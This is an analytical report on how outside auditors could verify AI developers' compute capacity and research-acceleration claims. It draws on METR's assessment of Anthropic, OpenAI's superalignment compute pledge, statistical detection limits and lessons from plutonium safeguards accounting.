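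The claim is therefore physically plausible, but chip purchases, electricity use and invoices cannot confirm it, because the difference between running 10,000 agents and 60,000 would be smaller than the error in any outside estimate of Anthropic's chip fleet. This matters to regulators worried about automated research, since 30,000 assistants working around the clock may need fewer chips than a single large training run.

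The table leaves out the compute agents use to read tokens and to run experiments. An agent working on a large body of code may read far more tokens than it writes, although software can save and reuse much of that computation. If one agent in 30 had an experiment running on 64 H100e, the experiments would use 64,000 H100e, more than twice the highest figure in the table. To measure how much compute agents' experiments actually use, an auditor would need the company's job records, which show whether a person or an agent started each job. Companies would need the same records to publish the comparison of AI-designed and human-designed experiments that the Institute for Progress wants.

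The number of agents also depends on which ones count as running. An agent that waits two hours for a test to finish uses almost no compute, but it might still be counted. Spending on agents is a better measure because it tracks the work they do, and Anthropic has shown its record of this spending to one outside group.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. On 5 November it published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which is the closest any outside group has come to publishing an audit of a developer's research activity.

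Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's effort equaled about two and a half full-time people over 11 weeks. METR took no payment from Anthropic but received free tokens, which it used mostly to analyze data. It held about 15 interviews, which by agreement excluded some particularly sensitive topics.

The data went well beyond anything in a prospectus. According to the METR passages that thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes at length, the material included:

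- benchmark scores for unreleased models
- training compute in many areas of the company's work
- past gains in the efficiency of algorithms, chip use and data
- headcount, and which staff members contributed to which advances
- code output and spending on AI agents over time
- internal staff surveys and documents about research that AI had done on its own

In a few cases Anthropic withheld information that it considered too sensitive. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR also lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

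Two Anthropic employees worked closely with METR, collected data and did some of the analysis. METR believes they know more than anyone else at the company about measuring how much AI speeds up research, which made them valuable guides. But under the American auditing standard, auditors consider whether data come from people who are not responsible for the figure being tested, and these two probably were responsible for it. METR also relied on Anthropic's own records throughout, so most of its evidence is not independent, although its conclusions are.

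#### The estimate of 1.9

METR tested the pace of progress much as an auditor would test a trend, by comparing how fast Anthropic's models improved before and after October 2025. It measured improvement with AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. Since October 2025, AECI has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

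The interval covers statistical error, but METR's choices about the data matter as well.

| Estimate | Result |
| --- | --- |
| METR's main estimate, AECI | 1.9 times (1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| Anthropic's own figure, published with its Haiku 5.5 model | 1.7 times |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times, and 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

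METR's figure is higher than Anthropic's 1.7 because METR included newer models that Anthropic had not released, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Anthropic finished training three of them between July and October. An outsider with access only to public models would have seen much weaker evidence. Thezvi thinks one could argue from the public models that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace.

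METR gives two possible explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. If the earlier figures were too low, some of the apparent acceleration would come from a misleading starting point. METR also warns that Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow for other reasons. Because the estimate is a ratio, it falls from 1.9 to about 1.6 if normal growth was 20% faster than METR's baseline.

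The index favors tasks whose answers are easy to check, and METR limits its conclusion to "well-specified tasks". Real research includes choosing which problems to work on, and progress there could be slower. The estimate could also be too low, because some growth rates had risen again recently and AECI has at times understated how much more useful the models had become in practice.

#### Compute growth and the role of AI

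More compute usually produces better models, so faster growth in training compute is the obvious alternative explanation for the acceleration. METR says it is confident that this was not the cause, because compute growing at its old rate would not explain why the rate of progress doubled. METR needed Anthropic's compute figures for both periods to make this argument, and outsiders do not have them.

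Anthropic's prospectus alone would have suggested a different conclusion from METR's statement about training compute. The company's spending on training, research and internal use rose almost fivefold between the first halves of 2025 and 2026, while the world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year. An outsider might reasonably have concluded that higher spending explained Anthropic's faster progress. Both findings can be true, because the spending also covers experiments and internal use, and because spending does not directly measure the number of operations performed. But METR's statement concerns training compute, and a rapid increase in compute for experiments could also speed up research.

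METR's very uncertain guess is that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. If progress is twice as fast as before, that guess implies it would be about 1.2 times as fast without AI. METR thinks other causes played a large role in late 2025. Interviewees told METR that AI mostly assists researchers and cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training by itself, although they described early signs that this may change.

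METR gave little weight to the staff's claim of a 12-fold gain because employees had answered informal Slack polls with little effort, and because speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company to the same degree. METR (2026) had raised a similar objection in May, when it reviewed Anthropic's February risk report. METR found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, and criticized the staff survey's sample size, coarse questions and framing.

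#### A public report that understated the pace

In its public August risk report, Anthropic described a large speedup of its research from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read the private version. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two, and the company thought this more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". From figures in the private version, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97.

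The public sentence was not false if the true factor was 1.97. But no method in this field can tell 1.97 from 2, and a reader would have taken the sentence to mean a factor well below 2. Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports METR's conclusion that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". Readers could not have discovered the understatement from the public version alone.

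The factor of two matters because faster progress can bring a company to one of its own safety thresholds. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but METR thinks they had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A developer near such a threshold has the same reason to round down as one whose training run comes close to 10^26 operations.

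#### Redactions and Anthropic's reply

In exchange for access, METR let Anthropic remove any non-public information from METR's report. METR could still say that Anthropic had removed material and whether METR's findings depended on it. METR submitted about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The cuts included a detailed description of the data and some of the findings behind METR's conclusions about risk. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, along with a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

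METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgment far more than is ideal, and says that much of what it saw has several plausible interpretations. Readers of financial accounts similarly rely on auditors, who do not publish their working papers, but the PCAOB can inspect those papers and investors can sue a careless auditor. No regulator has the job of inspecting METR's evidence.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and its responsible scaling officer, replied on the day of publication in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He wrote that he shared many of METR's conclusions and that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research by an amount that is hard to pin down. He acknowledged that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He said Anthropic redacted details of what drives the speedup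 because they are commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to go faster, which would worsen the risks METR describes. He thought redacting them was right but said Anthropic was still weighing the decision, and he promised that the company would publish its own analysis within weeks.

His argument explains why Anthropic would hide methods that work. It is a weaker reason to hide totals such as headcount or the growth rate of research compute, which reveal much less about how to copy Anthropic's work. How much an evaluator should be free to publish is a separate dispute.

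### OpenAI's 20% pledge

On 5 July 2023, OpenAI promised its "superalignment" team 20% of the compute the company had secured by that date, over four years. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike led the team.

Both leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute. A few days later, Fortune cited about half a dozen unnamed people who said that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and that its compute had never come close to 20%. The sources had an inside view, but Fortune did not publish usage records, so the report is strong testimony rather than a measurement.

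According to the same sources, OpenAI had never made clear how to calculate the 20%. Suppose it had secured 100,000 H100e by July 2023. Under one reading, the team would get 20,000 H100e for all four years. Under another, the 20% would be spread over the period, so the team would get 5%, or 5,000 H100e, each year. Under a third, OpenAI could provide almost nothing at first and most of the compute in the final year, so nobody could have said in May 2024 that the company had broken its promise.

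The pledge also became a smaller share of OpenAI's compute as the company grew, because it covered only the compute secured by July 2023. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had about 1.74 million H100e at the end of 2025. The 20,000 H100e in the example would be about 1% of that, although many people who remember the pledge probably think of it as a fifth of OpenAI's compute.

An auditor would have needed three facts to test the pledge: how much compute OpenAI had secured on 5 July 2023, how much the team used each month, and which other projects, if any, counted toward the 20%. Microsoft, then OpenAI's main cloud provider, could have confirmed most of the compute secured. The auditor would have needed OpenAI's own job records for the other two facts, and a definition of alignment research written before anybody started counting.

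## How large a misstatement the checks could detect

An auditor checking OpenAI's pledge would have to start from the company's total compute. The wider the interval around Epoch AI's estimate of that total, the more compute a company could leave out of a report before an outsider would probably notice. The detection limits here are calculated from Epoch AI's published intervals, using exp(2.49s) for an 80% chance of detection and exp(3.29s) for 95%. No auditor has tried these limits in practice. Where no published error exists, the calculation uses an assumed one, labeled as such.

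### The total capacity of one company

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had 1.74 million H100e at the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 1.25 million to 2.19 million. Dividing the natural logarithm of 2.19/1.25 by 3.29 gives a standard error s of about 0.17. At a 5% false-alarm rate, an auditor would investigate any report below about 1.31 million.

If the true figure is 1.74 million H100e, the check has an 80% chance of catching a report of 1.14 million, which omits 35% of the total, and a 95% chance of catching a report of 0.99 million, which omits 43%. It has a 50% chance of catching an omission of about 430,000 H100e, which is not much less than the compute at Amazon's whole Indiana campus.

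The same calculation works for the other large developers.

| Developer | Epoch AI's estimate, end of 2025 (million H100e) | s | Omission caught 80% of the time | Omission caught 95% of the time | Main inputs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 1.74 (1.25–2.19) | 0.17 | 35% | 43% | OpenAI's own gigawatts |
| Anthropic | 1.19 (0.84–1.72) | 0.22 | 42% | 51% | OpenAI's memo about Anthropic |
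| Google DeepMind | 1.58 (1.01–2.55) | 0.28 | 50% | 60% | Chip purchases and an estimated share of Google's fleet |
| Meta's AI laboratory | 1.00 (0.61–1.64) | 0.30 | 53% | 63% | Chip purchases and an assumed share of Meta's fleet |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.64 (0.59–0.79) | 0.09 | 20% | 25% | SpaceX's own chip counts |

SpaceXAI is harder to check than its narrow interval suggests. The interval is narrow because Epoch AI took the chip counts from SpaceX, and if SpaceX had misstated them, the estimate would contain the same error. The remaining uncertainty is mainly about how much of Colossus 2 was running on 31 December and how much capacity the company rented elsewhere. The intervals for Google DeepMind and Meta are much wider, but the fleet totals behind them come largely from chip makers' sales.

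The 35% figure for OpenAI has the same weakness. Epoch AI's model assumes a 90% probability that OpenAI's actual power is between 0.9 and 1.2 times the 1.9 GW it disclosed. If OpenAI had left out 35% of its power, the actual figure would be 1.54 times the disclosed one, which the model practically rules out. The 35% therefore applies only if someone other than OpenAI could supply an equally precise power figure.

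### Adding a second estimate

Epoch AI's estimate from OpenAI's cloud spending is 1.64 million H100e, with an interval from 1.14 million to 2.41 million. That gives an s of 0.23, so an auditor using this estimate alone would have an 80% chance of detecting an omission of 43%. If the two estimates had independent errors, the auditor could average them, giving more weight to the more precise one, and reduce s to 0.14. The auditor would then have the same chance of detecting an omission of 29%.

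But the estimates are not independent. The spending total of $16.3 billion comes from press reports, which presumably drew on OpenAI's own books. A company that wanted to hide a data center would leave its power out of the gigawatts it reports and might well keep the rent out of the spending total too. Both conversions are also based on Nvidia chips, so a large undisclosed fleet of another make would make both estimates wrong.

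| Situation | Omission caught 80% of the time |
| --- | --- |
| Power estimate alone, if it were independent of OpenAI | 35% |
| Spending estimate alone, if it were independent of OpenAI | 43% |
| Both, with independent errors | 29% |
| Both, with errors correlated at 0.5 | 34% |
| Both, when OpenAI's gigawatts omit the same compute as its report | 61% |

In the last case, the spending total is complete but the power estimate shrinks along with the reported figure, so the average reveals only about a third of the gap. The auditor would do better to use the spending estimate alone. Adding a source helps only if the company could not have distorted it in the same way.

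In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues reach a similar view about treaties between governments. They think one state can see the broad shape of another's investment in compute and power without that state's cooperation, and that imperfect tools have to compensate for one another's weaknesses. An outsider who uses only published data on a company is in much the same position.

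### What averaging over many sites removes

A developer's fleet is spread across many buildings, and an auditor can estimate each one separately. Epoch AI puts its estimates of a site's IT power within a factor of 1.4 of the true value in 80% of cases, which corresponds to an s of 0.26. For one site estimated only from its cooling equipment, the true power must therefore be about 1.9 times the reported power for the check to have an 80% chance of catching the difference, which means the developer would have left out 48% of the site's true power.

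Some errors are specific to one site, such as mistaking spare cooling towers for working ones, and these tend to cancel when the analyst adds up many sites. Other errors affect every site in the same direction. One example is an error in the overhead factor of 1.14 for computing equipment outside the AI servers. In its model of OpenAI, Epoch AI gives this factor a 90% range of 1.00 to 1.35, which is an s of 0.09. If the true factor is 1.25 rather than 1.14, the analyst will overestimate the number of chips at every site.

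The table assumes sites of equal size, each with a cooling error of 0.26, and compares the result with and without a shared conversion error of 0.10.

| Number of sites | Omission caught 80% of the time, no shared error | Omission caught 80% of the time, shared error of 0.10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 48% | 50% |
| 10 | 19% | 28% |
| 100 | 6% | 23% |
| Unlimited | 0% | 22% |

When the site estimates share an error, going from 10 sites to 100 barely helps. An auditor would gain more by measuring the overhead properly at two or three data centers, since that would correct the estimates at every site. The auditor should also look for shared mistakes in the cooling estimates. If Microsoft had used the Fairwater condensers at ten sites, the analyst might have misidentified them at all ten.

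Real fleets are also spread unevenly across sites. The Indiana campus held about 40% of Epoch AI's total for Anthropic at the end of 2025. If ten equal sites held the rest, the averaged cooling error would be 0.12, compared with 0.08 for 11 equal sites.

Averaging does not correct for sites that the analyst never found. The analyst could scale up the known sites to account for them, but if the 30% to 79% range for the coverage of Epoch AI's database applied to one developer, this would add an error of about 0.29, more than the cooling error at a single site.

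### How many training runs an omission could hide

A fleet of 1.74 million H100e running for a year at 30% of peak speed performs about 3.3 × 10^28 operations. A training run at the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP is 0.3% of that, so an undetected omission of 35% of the total equals about 110 such runs. If the chips computed with 16-bit numbers, the total would be half as large and the omission would equal about 55 runs.

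To detect an omission the size of one run, an auditor would need an expectation with a standard error of about 0.12%, roughly 140 times more precise than Epoch AI's estimate. Ordinary variation in the machines is larger than that. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) note in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, when discussing how temperature affects chips, that training speed rose and fell by 1–2% with the time of day when Meta trained Llama 3. So even with a perfect count of a company's chips, an auditor could not detect the omission of a single run.

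The problem gets worse as fleets grow while the legal threshold stays fixed. If OpenAI's capacity grew 3.3-fold in a year, matching the worldwide rate, a run of 10^26 operations would fall from 0.3% of the company's yearly total to 0.09%.

### Plutonium accounting

Nuclear inspectors faced this problem decades ago. Reprocessing plants dissolve spent reactor fuel and separate out the plutonium, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that none has gone missing. It aims to detect the loss of 8 kilograms, roughly enough for one weapon, which it calls a significant quantity.

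Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, returned to a 1990 analysis of Japan's large Rokkasho plant by Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Eight kilograms is about 0.1% of the plutonium that Rokkasho was designed to process in a year, and measurement errors at such plants were about 1%. The IAEA defined the smallest loss it could expect to detect as:

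Smallest detectable loss = 3.29 × relative measurement error × plutonium processed between inventories

The 3.29 is the same as in the detection formula for AI figures because the agency also wanted a 95% chance of detection and a 5% chance of a false alarm. With one inventory a year, the smallest detectable loss at Rokkasho was 246 kilograms, enough for about 30 weapons. By the same standard, an omission by OpenAI would have to equal about 140 training runs to be detected. The plant's measurements are 17 times more precise than Epoch AI's estimate but still fall far short of the goal.

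Actual discrepancies have been about this large. In January 2003 Japanese government scientists said that the reprocessing plant at Tokai had yielded 206 kilograms less plutonium since 1977 than it should have. In April the science ministry revised the gap to 59 kilograms, blamed a computational error and ruled out any diversion, according to The Japan Times' *Tokai plutonium removal figures revised* (2003). The plant had extracted 6.9 tonnes, so the remaining gap was less than 1% of the total, but it was enough plutonium for about seven weapons. Lyman doubted that anyone could know the revised figures so precisely, because they depended on the amount of plutonium left in waste, which is hard to measure.

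Accounting has also found real losses, though late. At the Thorp plant in Britain, a pipe leaked dissolved fuel containing about 190 kilograms of plutonium. The staff who kept the plant's material accounts gave the first warning, eight months after the leak began. Several safety instruments were not working at the time.

More frequent inventories make smaller losses detectable. If Rokkasho took one every month, with the same 1% error, the smallest detectable loss in a month would be about 20 kilograms. But a thief who took 15 kilograms a month would have 180 by the end of the year. CNIC's *Japan’s Separated Plutonium Inventory (as at 2004)*, from a Japanese group that campaigns against nuclear power, warns that yearly discrepancies below a weapon's worth can add up to more than one over several years. An inspector can add up the months too. If the monthly errors are independent, the smallest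 detectable loss over a year is about 71 kilograms, so the inspector would detect the missing 180. If every month has the same bias, the smallest detectable loss is 246 kilograms again, and the inspector would miss the theft. The same applies to an auditor who receives quarterly compute reports.

Lyman also argued that inspectors should accept more false alarms to catch smaller losses. An auditor of AI developers could make the same trade. With an estimate as precise as Epoch AI's for OpenAI, raising the false-alarm rate from 5% to 20% would reduce the smallest omission the auditor would catch 80% of the time from 35% to 25%. If five developers reported once a year, the auditor would investigate an average of one honest report a year, up from one every four years. That seems like little extra work, since the first step is only to ask a question.

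Compute is harder to audit than plutonium in one respect, because it can't be measured again after it is used. Missing plutonium still exists somewhere, so a plant can clean out its pipes and remeasure. An auditor checking chip time depends on logs and meter readings recorded at the time.

### Compute accounting

All the checks so far compare a reported total with an expected one. Compute accounting also covers what the chips did. The auditor adds up every use the developer declares, compares the sum with the chip time available and investigates any time left over. In Scher and Thiergart's description, the data center keeps a registry of its chips' activities, inspectors check it, and the operator then shows that too few chip-hours remain for a prohibited run.

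Suppose a cluster of 100,000 H100e has 220.8 million chip-hours in a 92-day quarter, and meters show that the chips were active for 210 million of them. The auditor converts each declared use into chip-hours by dividing its operations by the product of the chip's peak speed and an assumed utilization.

| Declared use | Operations | Assumed share of peak speed | H100e-hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
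| One large training run | 2.5 × 10^26 | 35% | 100 million |
| Smaller experiments | 5 × 10^25 | 25% | 28 million |
| Serving customers | 8 × 10^25 | 15% | 75 million |
| Total declared | 3.8 × 10^26 | | 203 million |
| Left over | | | 7 million |

Seven million hours at 35% of peak speed is enough for 1.7 × 10^25 operations, well short of a second run of 10^26, so the declaration looks complete.

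The conclusion depends on the auditor's assumption that the developer's software serves customers at 15% of peak speed. If the real figure is 30%, the declared answers need only 37 million hours, and the leftover grows to 44 million hours, enough for a training run of 1.1 × 10^26 operations. A developer that served customers twice as efficiently as the auditor believed could therefore train an undeclared model above the legal threshold while its reported compute still seemed to balance.

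Baker and colleagues treat this as the central difficulty, because a chip's utilization can range from under 1% to about 90% depending on the work, hardware and software. They describe three ways an inspector could deal with it.

| Method | How the inspector measures the total | How the inspector credits declared work | Weak point |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Assume efficiency | Active chip-hours | Hours the work would need if it ran efficiently | Honest but inefficient developers can't account for all their hours |
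| Estimate operations | Operations inferred from power use | Declared operations, with a cap on repeated ones | Energy per operation varies with the kind of work |
| Match patterns | Active chip-hours | Hours whose power or network pattern fits a verified job | A developer might compress a job and keep its pattern |

The first method would have prevented the trick in the example, because the inspector would attribute only 37 million hours to serving. But if the developer did serve customers at 15%, it would face questions about 44 million hours that it had used honestly. Baker and colleagues suggest basing the assumption on the best efficiency that developers achieve in practice and helping slower developers reach it, though competitors might object to that help.

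The example gives a rough detection limit. If errors are independent, at 10% in the hours for each declared use and 5% in the active hours, the error in the remainder is about 17 million hours. The smallest undeclared use that the auditor would catch 80% of the time is then 41 million hours, which is a fifth of the cluster's active time and almost exactly one run of 10^26. For a fleet the size of OpenAI's, with the same percentage errors, the limit would be about 18 such runs a quarter, so auditors would have to do the accounting cluster by cluster.

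The main gain is that a developer can no longer hide a run by leaving it out of its reports. To hide one, it has to report the chip time as something else, and inspectors can re-run a random sample of the declared jobs to see whether they happened. Baker and colleagues argue that chips suit this kind of accounting because they are specialized and take up a lot of space and power, whereas data and algorithms have almost no physical footprint.

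### What would sharpen the checks

Confirmations would improve capacity figures the most. If cloud providers confirm 90% of a developer's capacity with an error of 2%, and the auditor estimates the rest with an error of 25%, the combined s is about 0.03, and the check has an 80% probability of detecting a 7% omission. For OpenAI, an omission of that size would still equal about 24 runs a year. About two thirds of the remaining variance comes from the unconfirmed tenth, so the auditor should focus on finding the remaining providers rather than refining the figures already confirmed.

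Confirmations could also cover compute use. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, propose audits of the capacity that cloud companies provide to each customer. The auditor would calculate a customer's operations from the provider's allocation logs and compare them with the accelerator-hours billed to that customer. They rate the idea as new, of medium effectiveness and relatively invasive. They designed it to enforce export controls, but the same records would also be useful to an auditor checking an American developer.

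Meter data matter most at the level of a building. If the meter at a Stargate Abilene building with 127,000 H100e lets an auditor estimate chip use to within about 5%, the auditor would catch unreported work equal to 12% of the building's true use over a quarter, or about 7 × 10^25 operations. For the first time, the limit is below one run of 10^26. A developer could respond by spreading the run over 14 such buildings, roughly the size of OpenAI's fleet, so that it took up only 1.2% of each. If the auditor then added the 14 estimates together and their errors were independent, the limit for the whole fleet would be about 2.7 × 10^26 operations a quarter, or nearly three runs. If all 14 estimates relied on the same wrong figure for power usage effectiveness, the limit would be much higher.

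Meters also protect against faked equipment, because servers that don't work draw no power. Avellar and Grunewald recount that, in the 2026 Super Micro smuggling case, prosecutors accused the defendants of setting up replica servers with copied serial-number stickers to deceive inspectors. An inspector who only counted the servers might have been fooled.

A faster meter might reveal what kind of work the chips were doing. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026), power readings alone cannot separate AI training from other heavy computing such as climate simulation, and no published study had measured how often power-based detection of training raises false alarms. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) have since tested a narrower case by simulating the power use of data centers whose operators claimed to be running only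 inference. With a meter that took at least two readings a second, their method found at least 96% of undisguised training runs at a 1% false-alarm rate.

That detection rate is far better than any comparison of totals could achieve for a single run, but it comes from simulation, and ordinary utility meters are much too slow for this method. There would also be false alarms. If an auditor tested 1,000 clusters and 10 of them were secretly training, the method would flag about 10 clusters that were training and 10 that were not. Retesting the flagged clusters would help only if the false alarms came from chance and not from some permanent oddity of the cluster.

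Comparing one year with the next removes errors that affect both years equally. Epoch AI's estimates for OpenAI, each with an s of about 0.17, imply that its capacity grew about 4.5-fold in 2025. This growth figure is more precise than a single year's estimate only if the correlation between the two errors exceeds 0.5. If the errors were independent, its s would be 0.24. If they had a correlation of 0.8, perhaps because both estimates used the same assumptions about server power and the meaning of OpenAI's gigawatts, the s would be 0.11, and the check would detect a 24% understatement of growth. A company that left out 35% of its compute in both years would still report the correct growth, so the comparison would not detect the omission.

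Ratios between companies can work the same way. OpenAI's memo implied that Anthropic had about three quarters as much power capacity as OpenAI at the end of 2025, but Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much on cloud compute that year. Epoch AI suggests several innocent explanations, including cheaper chips, less efficient chips, and growth late in the year. An auditor would have had good reason to ask which explanation was right.

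### The limits compared

The table gives the smallest share of the true figure that a developer could omit and be caught by each check 80% of the time, with a 5% false alarm rate. It covers checks from every stage of the audit, including those on research figures that outsiders can barely measure. The METR row includes only statistical error, so the actual share is higher.

| Check | Figure tested | Standard error s and its origin | Smallest omission caught |
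| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chip-sales estimate with an interval spanning a factor of two | Chips a company owns | 0.21, Epoch AI | 41% |
| Power-based estimate | OpenAI's capacity | 0.17, Epoch AI | 35%, but circular |
| Spending-based estimate | OpenAI's capacity | 0.23, Epoch AI | 43%, partly circular |
| Cooling equipment at one site | IT power | 0.26, Epoch AI | 48% |
| Cooling equipment at ten sites | H100e | 0.13, partly assumed | 28% |
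| Provider confirmations for 90% of capacity | Total capacity | 0.03, assumed | 7% |
| Electricity meter at one building for a quarter | Chip use | 0.05, assumed | 12% |
| Compute accounting on 100,000 H100e for a quarter | Undeclared use | 0.08, assumed | 20%, or one run of 10^26 |
| Known chip-hours with utilization guessed at 30–50% | Training compute of one model | 0.16, range treated as a 90% interval | 32% |
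| Estimate that Epoch AI grades Speculative | Training compute of one model | 2.1, Epoch AI | 99.5% |
| Power and memory sensors | Operations performed | 0.06, test on a single-board computer | 14% |
| Subtracting serving costs from the compute bill | Anthropic's research compute | 0.28, assumed | 50% |
| METR's comparison of benchmark trends | Speedup of Anthropic's research | 0.16, METR | 33% |
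| Re-rating 300 randomly chosen items | Share of research that AI leads | 2.5 percentage points, sampling error | 6 percentage points |
| Chips needed to run the agents | Number of agents | Larger than the agents' whole footprint | None |

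## What happens when the figures disagree

When a check finds a discrepancy, the auditor still has to find out why the figures differ. Epoch AI's data on 2025 contain one that outsiders can investigate in some depth. Anthropic reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud compute that year, 42% of OpenAI's $16.3 billion. But OpenAI estimated that Anthropic had 1.4 GW of capacity at the end of the year, 74% of its own 1.9 GW. If both companies paid the same per gigawatt, the two percentages should roughly match, but they differ by a factor of almost 1.8.

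### Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025

Epoch AI lists four possible explanations. Anthropic's capacity may have grown mostly late in the year, its chips may be cheaper, its chips may do less computing per watt, or the figures may count different things. Anthropic's prospectus now makes it possible to estimate how much some of these factors matter.

Accounting explains a little of the disagreement. Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings* (2026) gives Anthropic's 2025 compute and infrastructure cost as $7.33 billion, 8% above the earlier press figure. Using this figure raises the spending ratio from 42% to 45%.

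Whether the figures measure facility power or IT power could matter more. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, describes a planned Anthropic site in Louisiana that would draw 330 MW to deliver 245 MW of usable compute, a ratio of 1.35. If OpenAI's 1.4 GW figure for Anthropic was facility power at that ratio and its 1.9 GW figure for itself was IT power, Anthropic had only about 1.04 GW of IT power, or 55% of OpenAI's.

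The spending figure covers a whole year, but the power figure is for the year's last day, so the comparison depends on when in the year the money was spent. Tom's Hardware puts Anthropic's compute bill at $2.33 billion for the first half of 2025, and the investor research site Sacra puts it at $4.38 billion for the first nine months. By subtraction, Anthropic spent $2.05 billion in the third quarter and $2.95 billion in the fourth. If its spending kept growing at that pace through the fourth quarter, its annual rate was about $14.1 billion by the end of December. OpenAI's was about $24.4 billion if its spending grew steadily, which raises the ratio of Anthropic's spending to OpenAI's to 58%.

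However, only Anthropic's quarterly figures are public. If OpenAI's spending was as concentrated late in the year as Anthropic's, its December rate was about $29 billion and the ratio is only 49%.

Cheaper chips could explain most of the remaining gap. *Musings on Reported Cost of Compute (Oct 2025)* (2025), an online essay, suggests that compute without Nvidia chips might cost up to 25% less, other things being equal. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon's Trainium2 chips made up about half of Anthropic's power capacity. If Trainium chips and Google's TPUs together made up three quarters and cost 25% less, Anthropic would have paid about 19% less per gigawatt than a company using only Nvidia chips. At Nvidia prices, its $14.1 billion would have been $17.4 billion, or 71% of OpenAI's rate.

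The discount on Google's chips may be larger. Epoch AI cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that Google's seventh-generation TPU costs 44% less per chip-hour than a GB200, but that is the cost to the owner, and Anthropic also pays Google's profit margin.

Differences in efficiency explain almost nothing, since Epoch AI's models imply about 865 H100e per megawatt for Anthropic and 892 for OpenAI, a difference of 3%. An auditor shouldn't add this difference to the price discount, as a gigawatt of Trainium chips is cheap partly because it does less computing.

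| Explanation | Effect on the ratios | Evidence that would settle it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Different accounting | Spending ratio rises from 42% to 45% | A line-by-line comparison of what each company counts as compute |
| Different definitions of power | Power ratio falls from 74% to 55% if only Anthropic's figure is facility power | OpenAI's calculations for its estimate, or meter readings |
| Late growth | Spending ratio rises from 45% to 58% | OpenAI's compute expense by quarter |
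| Cheaper chips | Spending ratio rises from 58% to 71% | Amazon's and Google's invoices, with hourly rates for each chip |
| Less efficient chips | About 3%, already part of the price effect | Chip counts by model |

Some of this evidence may become public. OpenAI has postponed its own share sale to next year, according to Hindustan Times, and a prospectus would probably include its quarterly costs. Journalist Ed Zitron reported that Anthropic spent $2.66 billion at Amazon in the first nine months of 2025 (relayed in OSnews' *This is how much Anthropic and Cursor spend on Amazon Web Services*). That leaves $1.72 billion of the $4.38 billion total for Google and everyone else, so a confirmation from Amazon would cover about 60% of the bill.

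The explanations bring the spending ratio close to 74%, but this is partly because the calculation uses the largest plausible discount and assumes steady growth at OpenAI. If every explanation in the table had its full effect, including a 25% discount on the whole fleet, honestly reported figures could differ by a factor of about 2.5. The comparison can therefore expose only a very large misstatement.

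Kim reports in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors* that OpenAI gave the 1.4 GW estimate for Anthropic in an investor memo with the subject line "Compute is the ballgame", where it described Anthropic as being on a "meaningfully smaller curve". If OpenAI exaggerated its lead, correcting the figures would raise the power ratio above 74% and widen the disagreement, so OpenAI's obvious motive can't explain it. Parekh also gives 1.4 GW for Anthropic, citing a construction newsletter, but the newsletter may have taken the number from OpenAI's memo.

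The size of the gap is disputed, but both comparisons support the judgment in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* that Anthropic was almost certainly well behind OpenAI in 2025.

### An order of inquiry

An auditor who finds a difference like this one can ask about definitions, then timing, then measurement error, and only then misstatement. Definitions come first because figures that count different things may not conflict at all, and asking each side one question may be enough to find out. Timing comes next because fleets grow so fast that, at the worldwide rate of 3.3-fold a year, two accurate figures for dates six months apart differ by a factor of 1.8. The two SpaceX contract values, for example, appeared to conflict only because the companies had enlarged the deal between their filings.

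The auditor then compares the remaining gap with the error in the estimates. Epoch AI's 90% intervals are 1.0 to 1.9 GW for Anthropic and 1.4 to 2.3 GW for OpenAI. If the errors are independent, the power ratio of 74% could be anywhere from about 50% to 110%. The 58% from the adjusted spending figures falls inside that range, while the original 42% does not. Measurement error could therefore account for the rest of the gap, even without a discount on chips.

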